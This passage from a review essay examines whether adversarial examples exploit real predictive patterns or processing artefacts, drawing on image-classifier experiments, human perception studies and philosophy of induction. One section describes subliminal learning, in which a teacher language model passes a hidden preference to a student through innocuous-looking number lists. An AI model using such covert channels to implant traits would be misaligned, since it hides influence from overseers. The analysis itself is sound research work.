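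They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures when all were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

The low score of 0.307 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Most of the visible content in a non-robust image comes from a randomly chosen photograph and is unrelated to the label. A method trained without labels will tend to learn that content and ignore the faint pattern added to it, so it would score badly even if the pattern were present in every real photograph of the class.

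In the reverse test, Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, starting from pure noise so that no photograph's own features interfered. A contrastive learner trained on the result reached 60.0% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%. This result is harder to explain away, because the supervised network had labels and still learned little that carried over to real photographs. The training objective therefore does affect which non-robust features a network can use, though the separation is only partial. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to just 70.3%, but a simplified version, which only pushed an image's activations away from their original values, lowered it to 33.2%.

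The experiments show that shared data cannot fully explain transfer, since adversarial examples made for one network often fail to fool another trained on the same photographs with a different objective. They do not show that the patterns are absent from the data. By definition, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, even if some models do not learn it. The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiments support.

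### Why robust datasets fall short

The two groups also disagree about why a network trained on the robust dataset is so much less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one (2.0% versus 61.6% at 8/255).

Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy was 12.4% when training included the usual flips and crops and 4.3% when it didn't. Networks that learned from robust images without labels were even less accurate. Li and colleagues inferred that some of the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data, so no dataset alone can remove it.

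Crawford and colleagues tested one version of that idea. If the remaining weakness consisted of bugs, successful attacks on the network should have low scores. At 8/255, only 6.4% of successful attacks scored below 0.05. Most of the attacks changed patterns that other networks also recognised. This fits their explanation, described in the previous section, that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features.

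Their result shows that non-robust features are enough to break the network at that budget. It does not rule out bugs, because a long attack with a large budget moves past them. At the smaller budget of 5/255, 22.6% of successful examples scored below 0.05, about twice the share for an ordinary network, so the network probably has bugs as well as non-robust features.

The disagreement is also narrower than it seems. Crawford and colleagues explain the return of non-robust features by saying that features are "defined by how the input is processed" to solve the task. This explanation is close to Li and colleagues' earlier argument, and it fits poorly with Crawford and colleagues' own premise that non-robust features belong to the data. On either account, cleaning the training images is not enough to make a network robust.

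### A parallel in language models

A similar question arises in research on language models. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model that has been set up to favour owls writes lists of numbers with no visible connection to owls, and a "student" model trained on those lists starts to name owls as its favourite animal. In early experiments the effect appeared mainly when both models started from the same weights, which suggested that the numbers carried a signal that could affect only copies of the same network.

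Only one of the works found here compares this directly with adversarial examples. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a researcher's blog post, suggests that some number features happen to overlap with animal features in a particular model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the effect to model-specific side effects of a direction in the model's activations. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student. The transferred preference became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another, as one would expect if accidental connections carry the signal.

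*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the signal can also transfer between small models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though much more weakly. In the tests with number lists, 97% of students built from the teacher's own base model beat every control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. An effect that small could easily have gone undetected in a handful of failed attempts.

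### Is transfer the right test?

An adversarial example that transfers doesn't necessarily exploit a pattern in the data, because networks with the same design or the same flawed training sample may share a fault. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists several explanations of transfer, including similar decision boundaries, similar architectures and shared features of the data. In Nakkiran's black-and-white task, every network trained on the same 10,000 images would have to fit the same wrong labels, so their faults might overlap although the task contains no fragile pattern. Crawford and colleagues use four extra networks with the same architecture and training images as the network under attack, so their score would count such a shared fault as a feature.

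Failure to transfer can also be misleading, because an example may exploit a real pattern that other networks fail to learn. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a large study in which examples aimed at a chosen label did not transfer between architectures. Tang and colleagues found that subliminal transfer between two models can be strong in one direction and weak in the other, so a failure may be due to the receiving network rather than the signal.

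Changing only the random starting weights is therefore a reasonable way to find patterns that a single training run produced by chance. Changing the architecture or the training objective tests how widely a pattern is used, not whether it exists. Usefulness has to be measured separately, since *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports that networks sometimes learn features that are neither useful nor robust.

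The shifted-target experiment comes closer to testing whether a pattern belongs to the data, because a new network must use the small changes to classify real photographs correctly. But a poor score may mean only that the new network was poorly suited to learning the pattern. The experiment also needs a whole dataset of altered images, so it cannot show whether any single adversarial example is a bug.

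## What kinds of non-robust feature have been identified?

The relabelling experiments show that fragile predictive patterns exist, but they don't identify any specific one. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still describes the key question as which features are both useful and non-robust. Researchers have built such features by hand, derived them from a simplified model of training, computed them from the mathematics of very wide networks, and looked for them in the fine detail of images. These approaches use different criteria, so one pattern can belong to several of the resulting categories.

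### The linear case

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, started with the simplest kind of feature, a weighted sum of the input values:

f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ

Here a is the list of weights, and aᵀx is the weighted sum of the inputs. Each input has mean zero, and Σ (sigma) is the table of how the inputs vary together. The Σ-norm ‖a‖_Σ is the square root of aᵀΣa, which is the standard deviation of aᵀx. Dividing aᵀx by this norm gives the feature a variance of one, as the definition requires.

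Because f is linear, f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ). The worst-case average therefore splits in two:

E[ inf over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] = E[ y · f(x) ] + inf over δ of y · f(δ)

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is the damage the attacker can do, and it is the same for every image. It doesn't depend on the label either, because an attacker who may add δ may also subtract it. The furthest that a change of size ε can move the weighted sum is ε‖a‖\*, where ‖a‖\* is called the dual norm of a. So

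robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

If the budget caps the change to each value separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If the budget caps the L2 norm of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), the dual norm is the L2 norm of the weights.

The formula gives the same result as before for the average of 3,072 pixel values. The weights add up to 1 and the average has a standard deviation of about 0.01016, so a change of 0.02 per value reduces the feature by 0.02 / 0.01016, or about 1.97, from 0.984 to −0.984.

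The formula also explains why some features resist attack. A feature that varies a lot between ordinary images has a large ‖a‖_Σ, so a small change makes little difference to it. Goh plotted usefulness against robustness for the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. His features were the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. The directions that captured fine detail were both less robust and less useful. None was clearly both useful and fragile, so he built features that were, in two ways.

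### Ensembles and containments

For an ensemble feature, Goh took every direction below a chosen level of robustness, reversed those that pointed to the wrong class, and added them up. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.05 with the label. Their sum has a correlation of 0.5, ten times that of any one input. The attacker's penalty doesn't change, because the sum's standard deviation and its dual norm both grow by a factor of ten. (Goh calls the ingredients non-useful, but they must correlate with the label at least slightly, or adding them would achieve nothing.)

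A containment feature mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. For example, a feature could add two uncorrelated inputs with weights of 0.01 and 1. The first input has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The second has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no correlation with the label. After weighting, each has a standard deviation of 0.01, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.0141. The feature's usefulness is 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.0141, or 0.57. With a total budget of 0.1, its penalty is 0.1 / 0.0141, or 7.07.

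| Feature | Usefulness | Penalty at ε = 0.1 | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 weak inputs | 0.05 | 10 | −9.95 |
| Ensemble of all 100 | 0.50 | 10 | −9.5 |
| Robust input alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Useless input alone | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Containment, weights 0.01 and 1 | 0.57 | 7.07 | −6.5 |

The containment meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, but all its information about the label comes from the first input, which the attacker can hardly affect. Goh considered this a flaw in the definition and wrote that no succinct definition yet separated containments from ensembles.

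Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that containments cannot explain the shifted-target result, for the reason given earlier. In this example, an attack moves the useless input by about 0.1, or ten of its standard deviations, and the robust input by 0.001, so the robust input still indicates the original class. Networks may still have containments, but something else must account for the 43.7% accuracy.

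Buckner suggests that scientists should treat the two kinds differently. They might keep ensembles, which he compares to a "texture" that people can't recognise, and drop containments, because a better feature is always available (in the example, the robust input alone scores 0.80 against 0.57). But he mistakenly describes an ensemble as useful and robust, whereas Goh's ensembles are useful and non-robust. Combining fragile signals makes them more predictive but just as easy to attack, so a science that relied on ensembles would be fragile too.

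### Small parts of larger patterns

Springer and colleagues proposed dividing fragile features by what they respond to. They argued that some, which they called entangled, respond to small pieces of a larger robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Others might respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to any robust pattern.

To test for entanglement, they trained a network on adversarial examples with random target labels, so that it would learn to use only fragile features. They then tested it on images in which only robust features should be informative. They made these images with the robust-dataset method, which copies an adversarially trained network's features into unrelated images. If fragile and robust features were independent, the network would do no better than guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The network scored between 21.4% and 23.4% when the copied features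 came from networks trained with total budgets from 1/16 to 1.

Leakage of robust features into the random-target set could explain some of that. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shifted targets, where the visible content points to the wrong class and should push the score below 10%. The resulting network scored between 11.0% and 14.3%. They treat this as a lower bound on the effect of entangled features, though the margin over 10% is small. Scores on the nine-class version of ImageNet were higher, at 21.8% to 24.4% for budgets of 1/16 and above, but the stated guessing rate of 11.1% is an unsafe baseline because that collection contains many dog breeds.

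The test also assumes that the copied images contain no fragile features of their own, but Crawford and colleagues found in 2026 that such images do. This leaves two explanations that both fit the published scores. The copying may have carried over fragile features unrelated to the robust ones, in which case the test provides little evidence about entanglement. Or robust features may consist partly of fragile ones, as Crawford and colleagues suspect, in which case copying robust features inevitably copies fragile ones too, and Springer and colleagues are right.

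Springer and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better to other architectures when they are made on a network with a little adversarial training. Examples aimed at a chosen label mostly failed to transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50, but transferred far better when the source was adversarially trained with a total budget of about 1/16. This suggests that networks share slightly robust features more widely than very fragile ones, but it doesn't show that the fragile features are pieces of the robust ones.

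### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, located the non-robust part of the learned features in the weights of individual units and proved how it gets there for a simplified task. In their model, each image combines about k patterns from a much larger dictionary of d patterns, plus noise. The label depends on a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. A network with one hidden layer learns to classify these images by gradient descent.

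After ordinary training, many of its units have weights of roughly this form, with constants omitted:

wᵢ ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) × (sum of all the other patterns, each signed by the class it favours)

The first term, Mⱼ, is a single dictionary pattern and is robust. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a small amount of every other pattern in the dictionary.

Suppose the dictionary has 10,000 patterns and each image contains 25 of them, at strengths of +0.2 or −0.2. The unit then gives each of the other patterns a weight of 0.0025. On an ordinary image, the mixture adds up 25 contributions of 0.0005 that mostly cancel, for a typical total of about 0.0025. An attacker can instead change the strength of all 10,000 patterns by 0.002 each, which is a total change of 0.2 in Euclidean norm. The attacker chooses the sign of each change so that the contributions all add up, and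 the mixture responds with 10,000 × 0.0025 × 0.002, or 0.05. This is twenty times its usual response, and it occurs in every unit that has the mixture.

Gradient descent builds the mixture because each step moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average. The signed sum of all the patterns correlates with the label, so each unit picks up a little of that sum at every step, even when the network could classify accurately without it. Ordinary images barely activate the mixture, so ordinary training doesn't remove it later.

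Allen-Zhu and Li proved that in this setting the trained network classifies almost all ordinary inputs correctly but almost none under attack, even with unlimited training data. The successful attack depends on the data, not the network's random starting weights, which explains why it transfers between networks. They also proved that adversarial training makes the network robust while changing its weights very little. They call this feature purification because adversarial training mostly cleans existing features rather than adding robust ones or deleting fragile ones.

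In real networks (AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10), most units' weights changed direction only slightly during adversarial training, while the ResNet-34's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to more than 42%. This shows that a small change in weights can accompany a large gain in robustness, but not that the part removed was a dense mixture. The less direct evidence for that is that attacks on the ordinary networks produced perturbations spread over many patterns, while those on the adversarially trained networks looked more like parts of real images.

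A recent toy experiment suggests the opposite. Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) trained small networks to compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. (Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions.) He multiplied 30 inputs by 6 and called them robust, and divided the other 70 by 5 and called them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, adversarial training made the network discard exactly the 70 non-robust inputs. At two of these levels, ordinary training discarded none.

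The set-up nearly guarantees this outcome. Elimadi set the budget at a tenth of the average input's size, or about 1, while a non-robust input never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore overwhelm any non-robust input, and the network loses little by ignoring them. The task also has no labels, so these inputs are non-robust only in the sense of being faint. Elimadi partly acknowledges this when he calls his version of the categories an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training can delete whole features when they are faint enough. It doesn't contradict the proof by Allen-Zhu and Li, which concerns a different task, and neither result shows which process dominates in a large image classifier.

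### Features from the tangent kernel

Most of these proposals infer fragile features indirectly. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) show how to write them as explicit functions. The neural tangent kernel, Θ, measures the similarity between two images for a given network. It is large when a small change to the network's weights would change its output on both images in the same way. For an infinitely wide network trained in very small steps, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the trained network's output has an exact formula.

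That formula splits into a sum of separate functions, one for each eigenvector vᵢ of the table of similarities between training images:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) × Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

X is the set of training images and Y is their labels. Each eigenvector is a pattern of similarity among the training images, and its eigenvalue λᵢ measures that pattern's strength. Each f⁽ⁱ⁾ takes an image and returns a number, so it fits the definition of a feature, and researchers can attack it separately. Tsilivis and Kempe measured each feature's accuracy on held-out images before and after a single-step attack, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes.

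The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and wide networks learn these first. Some were easy to interpret. In the car and plane task, one seemed to track the dominant colour and another horizontal edges. Many of the first 100 looked random to people, and these were accurate on ordinary images but failed under attack. The leading features were similar across seven kernels, each derived from a different architecture.

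Tsilivis and Kempe could not build a classifier that was both accurate and robust by keeping only the robust features, although that should be possible if the features separate this cleanly. Their criterion may be part of the reason. They count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero, so a two-class feature that is right 20% of the time under attack could qualify, even though it does worse than guessing and is non-robust by the standard definition. Allen-Zhu and Li had also proved, for their dictionary task, that no classifier built on the tangent kernel of their network can do much better than guessing under attack, although an adversarially trained network can.

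The method's main limit is that practical networks are not infinitely wide. Their kernels change during training, and Tsilivis and Kempe found that adversarial training changes them faster and gives more weight to the leading features. The explicit list of features therefore describes an idealised network, and a practical one such as ResNet-50 may use different features.

### High-frequency patterns

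Another proposal is that non-robust features are the fine detail in an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are sharp edges and fine texture. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) summarises earlier findings that high frequencies improve the accuracy of convolutional networks and that ordinary training leaves networks more sensitive to changes in high frequencies. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) averages the adversarial perturbations for several classifiers and reports that the shared part tends to oppose the image's own high-frequency content.

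Other results show that this is a tendency and not a rule:

- *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that middle and high frequencies do the damage in convolutional networks, but low and middle ones do it in transformers, a different architecture.
- *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.
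- *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted attacks on models that process both images and text to one frequency band at a time. With a budget of 8/255, low-frequency and high-frequency attacks were both highly effective.

Low-frequency features can also be non-robust. The pixel average, which measures overall brightness, is the lowest-frequency component of an image, yet in the worked example it was non-robust at ordinary perturbation budgets.

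*Natural Jammers* examines what high frequencies do in unaltered photographs. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the images and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0%, which the paper calls the spurious set, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%, which it calls the jammed set. The paper argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary network in the jammed set, even without an attacker.

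When the researchers filtered out high frequencies, the ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. A stronger filter cut its accuracy on the spurious images from 100% to 23.7%. Some of this follows from how they chose the sets. Accuracy can only rise from 0% and fall from 100%, so any alteration that flips borderline answers would have these effects. For example, cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 jammed images out of the set and 873 new ones in. The researchers interpret this as fragility moving from image to image, but a large group of borderline images would behave in the same way.

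In a more informative test, they took the high frequencies of a jammed image and combined them with the low frequencies of an image that both networks had classified correctly. If the fine detail alone carried the wrong class, the hybrid should often get the jammed image's wrong label. It did so in 0.17% of pairs, whereas splitting a jammed image and putting its own parts back together preserved the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The misleading effect therefore depends on how fine detail lines up with the rest of the picture. (The low frequencies of the second image also favour its correct label, so a weaker push towards the wrong class could have gone unnoticed.)

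The jammed set is a category of images, not of features. A useful feature only has to correlate with the label on average, so it will sometimes indicate the wrong label on an ordinary photograph. Membership also depends on the networks, and the jammed sets of two different architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined images.

### Buckner's three cuts

Buckner's scheme sorts features by what a scientist could do with them. It first separates features that predict the label on new data from those that don't. It then separates the predictive features that people can understand from those they can't. Finally, it classifies the inscrutable features as either patterns inherent in the data or artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced when a processing method interacts with the world.

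Researchers can make the first division with held-out data, as the relabelling experiments do for fragile features. The second division is flawed because Buckner equates "non-robust" with "inscrutable". The two often coincide, as in the kernel features that looked random to people, but not for the pixel average. Such a feature would fall on the robust side of the second division and never reach the third, although researchers might still want to know whether it is an artefact. Replacing the second division with two questions, whether the feature is vulnerable to attack and whether people can understand it, would fix this.

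### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Criterion | Test | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles and containments (Goh) | What a fragile feature is made of | Build it from known parts; train on shifted labels | The definition doesn't separate the two, and the test covers a whole dataset, not one feature |
| Entangled and independent features (Springer and colleagues) | Whether a fragile feature is part of a robust pattern | Train on fragile features, test on robust ones | The test images also contain fragile features |
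| Dense mixtures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Which part of a unit's weights adversarial training removes | Proof for a dictionary model; compare weights before and after | In real networks, the evidence that the removed part is a dense mixture is indirect |
| Kernel features (Tsilivis and Kempe) | Accuracy of each eigenvector's function under attack | Attack each function separately | Describes infinitely wide networks; keeping only the robust features doesn't give a robust classifier |
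| Frequency bands | How fine the pattern is | Filter images or restrict attacks to one band | The vulnerable band varies with architecture and dataset |
| Jammed and spurious images (*Natural Jammers*) | Which of two networks is right | Filter, crop and recombine images | Sorts images, not features, and depends on the pair of networks |
| Three cuts (Buckner) | Prediction, human understanding, origin | Held-out data for the first cut; no agreed test for the third | Equates fragile with inscrutable |

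The closest overlap is between dense mixtures and ensembles. The mixture in Allen-Zhu and Li's model is a signed sum of many patterns that each correlate weakly with the label, which is how Goh describes an ensemble. A whole unit in that model combines one robust pattern with a small fragile addition. It looks more like a containment, except that the fragile part does carry some information about the label.

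Entangled features could also be ensembles, if a network detects small pieces of a dog that are individually weak and adds them up. A kernel feature with a small eigenvalue could fit almost any of the other descriptions, since the eigenvalue measures how strongly a pattern appears in the training images, not what the pattern consists of. Features in any of these categories can be high- or low-frequency. For example, an ensemble can pool faint high-frequency textures or, like the pixel average, a uniform shift in brightness, which is low-frequency.

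## Are they real patterns or artefacts of processing?

People may distrust a non-robust feature even when it predicts the label on new photographs, because the network that detects the pattern might also have produced it. Psychologists can test part of this worry by checking whether people really cannot perceive these patterns.

### Brief glimpses and near-identical pairs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise. The viewers then chose between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At that speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a weak influence on their answers may be detectable.

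The researchers designed the changes to fool ten networks at once. They first blurred each network's input roughly as the human eye does, because detail too fine for the eye could not affect human viewers. They limited the changes to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Viewers could see the changes, but the researchers judged them too small to alter which class a person with unlimited time would choose.

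Any visible noise might cause errors by degrading the picture, so the researchers ran two controls. In the first, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more errors with the upright version. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. In the second, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". Viewers chose the class the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time in all three image groups, which degraded pictures alone would not explain.

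The effect was small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same images with high confidence. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same data, since the participant numbers match for every task. They found that error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. They also gave the dog and cat task to 50 new people with no time limit. These people made errors on 13.5% of images with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control, so some of the original effect may come from large changes that hide part of the animal.

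Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, in three experiments with almost 400 people each. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In the most informative experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked some participants which version looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. Someone who preferred the sharper or less noisy version would choose the same one whichever question they were asked.

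People's choices followed the perturbations slightly more often than chance. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, they agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. Across all four budgets, the human figure was between 55% and 57%.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that people respond to the non-robust part of the change. Goh's leakage test showed that an attack also shifts robust features slightly towards the target. When two images of an omelette are otherwise identical, a slightly stronger ear-shaped edge in one could be enough to make people choose it. A further experiment fits this explanation. People preferred images made with transformers to images made with convolutional networks,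 and the transformers' perturbations contained more edges. The preference also correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a network's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look like no particular object but that a network confidently labels "baseball" or "bagel". Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading surface textures.

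Across eight experiments, 81% to 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and reported how often the average participant agreed, which gives a different impression.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
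| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the two tasks with 48 labels, participants counted as above chance if they matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images, and half of those with one match counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this method. All 335 people in these tasks agreed with the machine on fewer than half the images.

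They also ran five experiments. One used ten of the fooling images, including a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", out of 1,000 possible labels, with more than 99% confidence. People chose from four labels for each image, one of which was the network's. When the other three were drawn at random from the original list, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers instead picked competing labels that shared some visible property with the image, such as "lighter" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, against 25% for guessing. In another experiment, at least nine out of ten networks agreed on each image's label, but people chose that label less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

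People do pick up something in these images, but mostly it lets them rule out unsuitable labels. Zhou and Firestone have a sensible explanation for why the network goes further. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier can't express that difference because it must always pick the best label on its list.

But this dispute is mainly about visible patterns, so it has little bearing on non-robust features. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could decipher the classic attack, which spreads tiny changes over a whole photograph. They suggest that the limit there may be the eye's resolution rather than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks, because changes of colour or pose, which people see easily, also fool networks.

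### Robust features and human categories

If people ignore non-robust features, a network that has also learned to ignore them should be better at finding changes that affect people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this with nine classes of animal. It allowed a total change (L2 norm) of 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly over the image. Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected what people reported. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of reports no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

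This supports the view that ordinary networks use patterns that people mostly don't. But the patterns that survive adversarial training are not necessarily ones that people use. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained networks labelled differently, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, whereas the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

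The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who disagreed with one agreed with the other. Those network scores therefore had to average 50% across all four networks, and they show only that no network was a clearly better guide to human answers than the other three. Another 17 robust networks, which had no role in making the pictures, provide a better comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust networks agreed with people more.

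Whether people use a feature doesn't settle where it comes from, and neither does its robustness.

### Neither signal nor noise

Buckner argues that early arguments about adversarial examples left out artefacts, which come from the interaction of a processing method with the world. Those arguments tended to assume that a network had either found a real pattern or fitted random accidents in its training images. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is an artefact that indicates the position and strength of a bright light, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light.

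Human perception can produce artefacts too. On one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other visual migraines during his time in Germany. The aura therefore perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

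His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, which is called a Fourier series. Take a signal that jumps from −1 to +1 and back at regular intervals. Its series is

(4/π) × ( sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + … )

With five waves, the sum overshoots just after the jump and peaks at about 1.18, although the signal never exceeds 1. With 125 waves, the peak is 25 times closer to the jump but still about 1.18 high. The overshoot approaches roughly 9% of the size of the jump, and no finite number of waves removes it. It reliably shows where the jump is but makes the signal look higher than it is. Someone who knows how the overshoot arises can use it to locate the jump and correct for it when estimating the signal's height.

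The Doppler effect is a similar case. When an ambulance with a 700 Hz siren drives past at 25 metres per second, a bystander hears about 755 Hz as it approaches and 652 Hz as it leaves. A listener who knew nothing about sound waves might conclude that the siren itself had changed pitch. Once physicists understood that the change comes from relative motion, they could use it to measure speed.

Neural networks can produce artefacts of their own. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces a faint checkerboard pattern in network-generated images to a step called deconvolution. The networks build an image from a coarse grid, and deconvolution spreads each grid value over a small patch of the larger image. The pattern appears because these patches overlap unevenly. If patches are three pixels wide and start every two pixels, then in one dimension the pixels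 alternate between being covered by one patch and by two. In two dimensions, each pixel is covered by one, two or four patches.

The pattern shows that a network probably made the image, and Buckner suggests that it can also indicate where the edges of objects tend to lie. But a viewer would be wrong to take it for the texture of a wall or a face. Replacing deconvolution with a step that enlarges the image and then filters it removed the checkerboards.

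These examples show a gap in the standard evidence for non-robust features. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a signal contains a jump. The height of the overshoot is a function of the signal and correlates with the correct answer, so it is a useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. It would work equally well on new signals. Testing on held-out data can therefore distinguish a predictive pattern from noise, but it cannot show whether the pattern is a property of the thing being classified or an artefact of processing.

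In photographs, artefacts can also come from the camera, the software that compresses the file and the process that shrinks the picture to the dataset's size. If people tend to photograph dogs and cats with different equipment or in different light, these steps could leave faint patterns that differ between the classes. We can't tell from the shifted-target experiment whether a predictive pattern comes from the dogs themselves or from the way people photograph them.

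### Goodman's riddle

Buckner connects this problem to an older one about which patterns we should expect to continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Buckner's version describes anything that is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two predict different colours after time t. Everyone expects green, and Goodman asked what justifies this.

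Goodman argued that whether "grue" looks like an artificial combination of two colours and a date depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue before t, and bleen afterwards", and complain that green is the artificial one. He concluded that we prefer green because it is entrenched in the way we already classify things, which may be an accident of history.

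W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that natural selection explains the preference. It favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity tracked patterns that helped them survive, so we have some practical reason to trust the properties that strike us as natural, as a starting point. But Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever classifications made their theories most successful.

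Quine's argument doesn't support features that people can't recognise, because natural selection never shaped us to notice them, but it doesn't count against them either. Buckner suggests that deep networks might give science a different starting point, free of the limits of human perception. If the networks' features allow better prediction and control, someone who shares Quine's practical outlook should be willing to use them.

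Grue and green agree on every emerald examined before t, so no evidence yet favours either. Non-robust features have already predicted labels on images that the networks never saw in training, but test images from the same collection as the training images are like more emeralds examined before t. A harder test uses images from elsewhere, such as photographs taken by other people with other cameras. The relabelled networks did well on CIFAR-10.1, but it was built to resemble the original dataset, so it tests them only modestly beyond the original data.

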